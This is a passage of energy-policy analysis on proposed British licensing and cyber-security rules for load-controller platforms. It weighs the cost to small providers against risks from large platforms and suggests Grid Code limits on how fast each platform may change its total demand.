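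The objections concern whether the rules are proportionate and well targeted. DESNZ itself found no example anywhere of a cyber-attack on a load controller on which to base the rules. Its analysis of the separate licence suggests that compliance could cost some small companies more than 10% of their revenue, though few companies could supply good figures. If small companies leave the market, their customers will move to larger platforms, and control will become more concentrated. 4E TCP adds that special requirements in a small national market can raise prices or drive manufacturers away. Energy Systems Catapult's *Response to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero’s consultation* argues for risk-based rules that are phased in and leave room for small, innovative providers.

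These are good reasons to exempt a company with 200 heat pumps, but weak reasons to leave a 500 MW platform unregulated. The more serious objection is that cyber-security rules make it harder to steal a password or tamper with a command, but don't address herding that happens without an attack.

The British licence offers a possible remedy, because it will require load controllers to join the Grid Code and the Distribution Code, the technical rulebooks for connecting to the networks. DESNZ is letting the bodies that run those codes decide which requirements should apply. These bodies could limit how fast each platform may change its total demand, with exceptions for contracted services. To cover the cases in the table, the limit would also have to apply to manufacturers' clouds and business customers, many of which the licence exempts.
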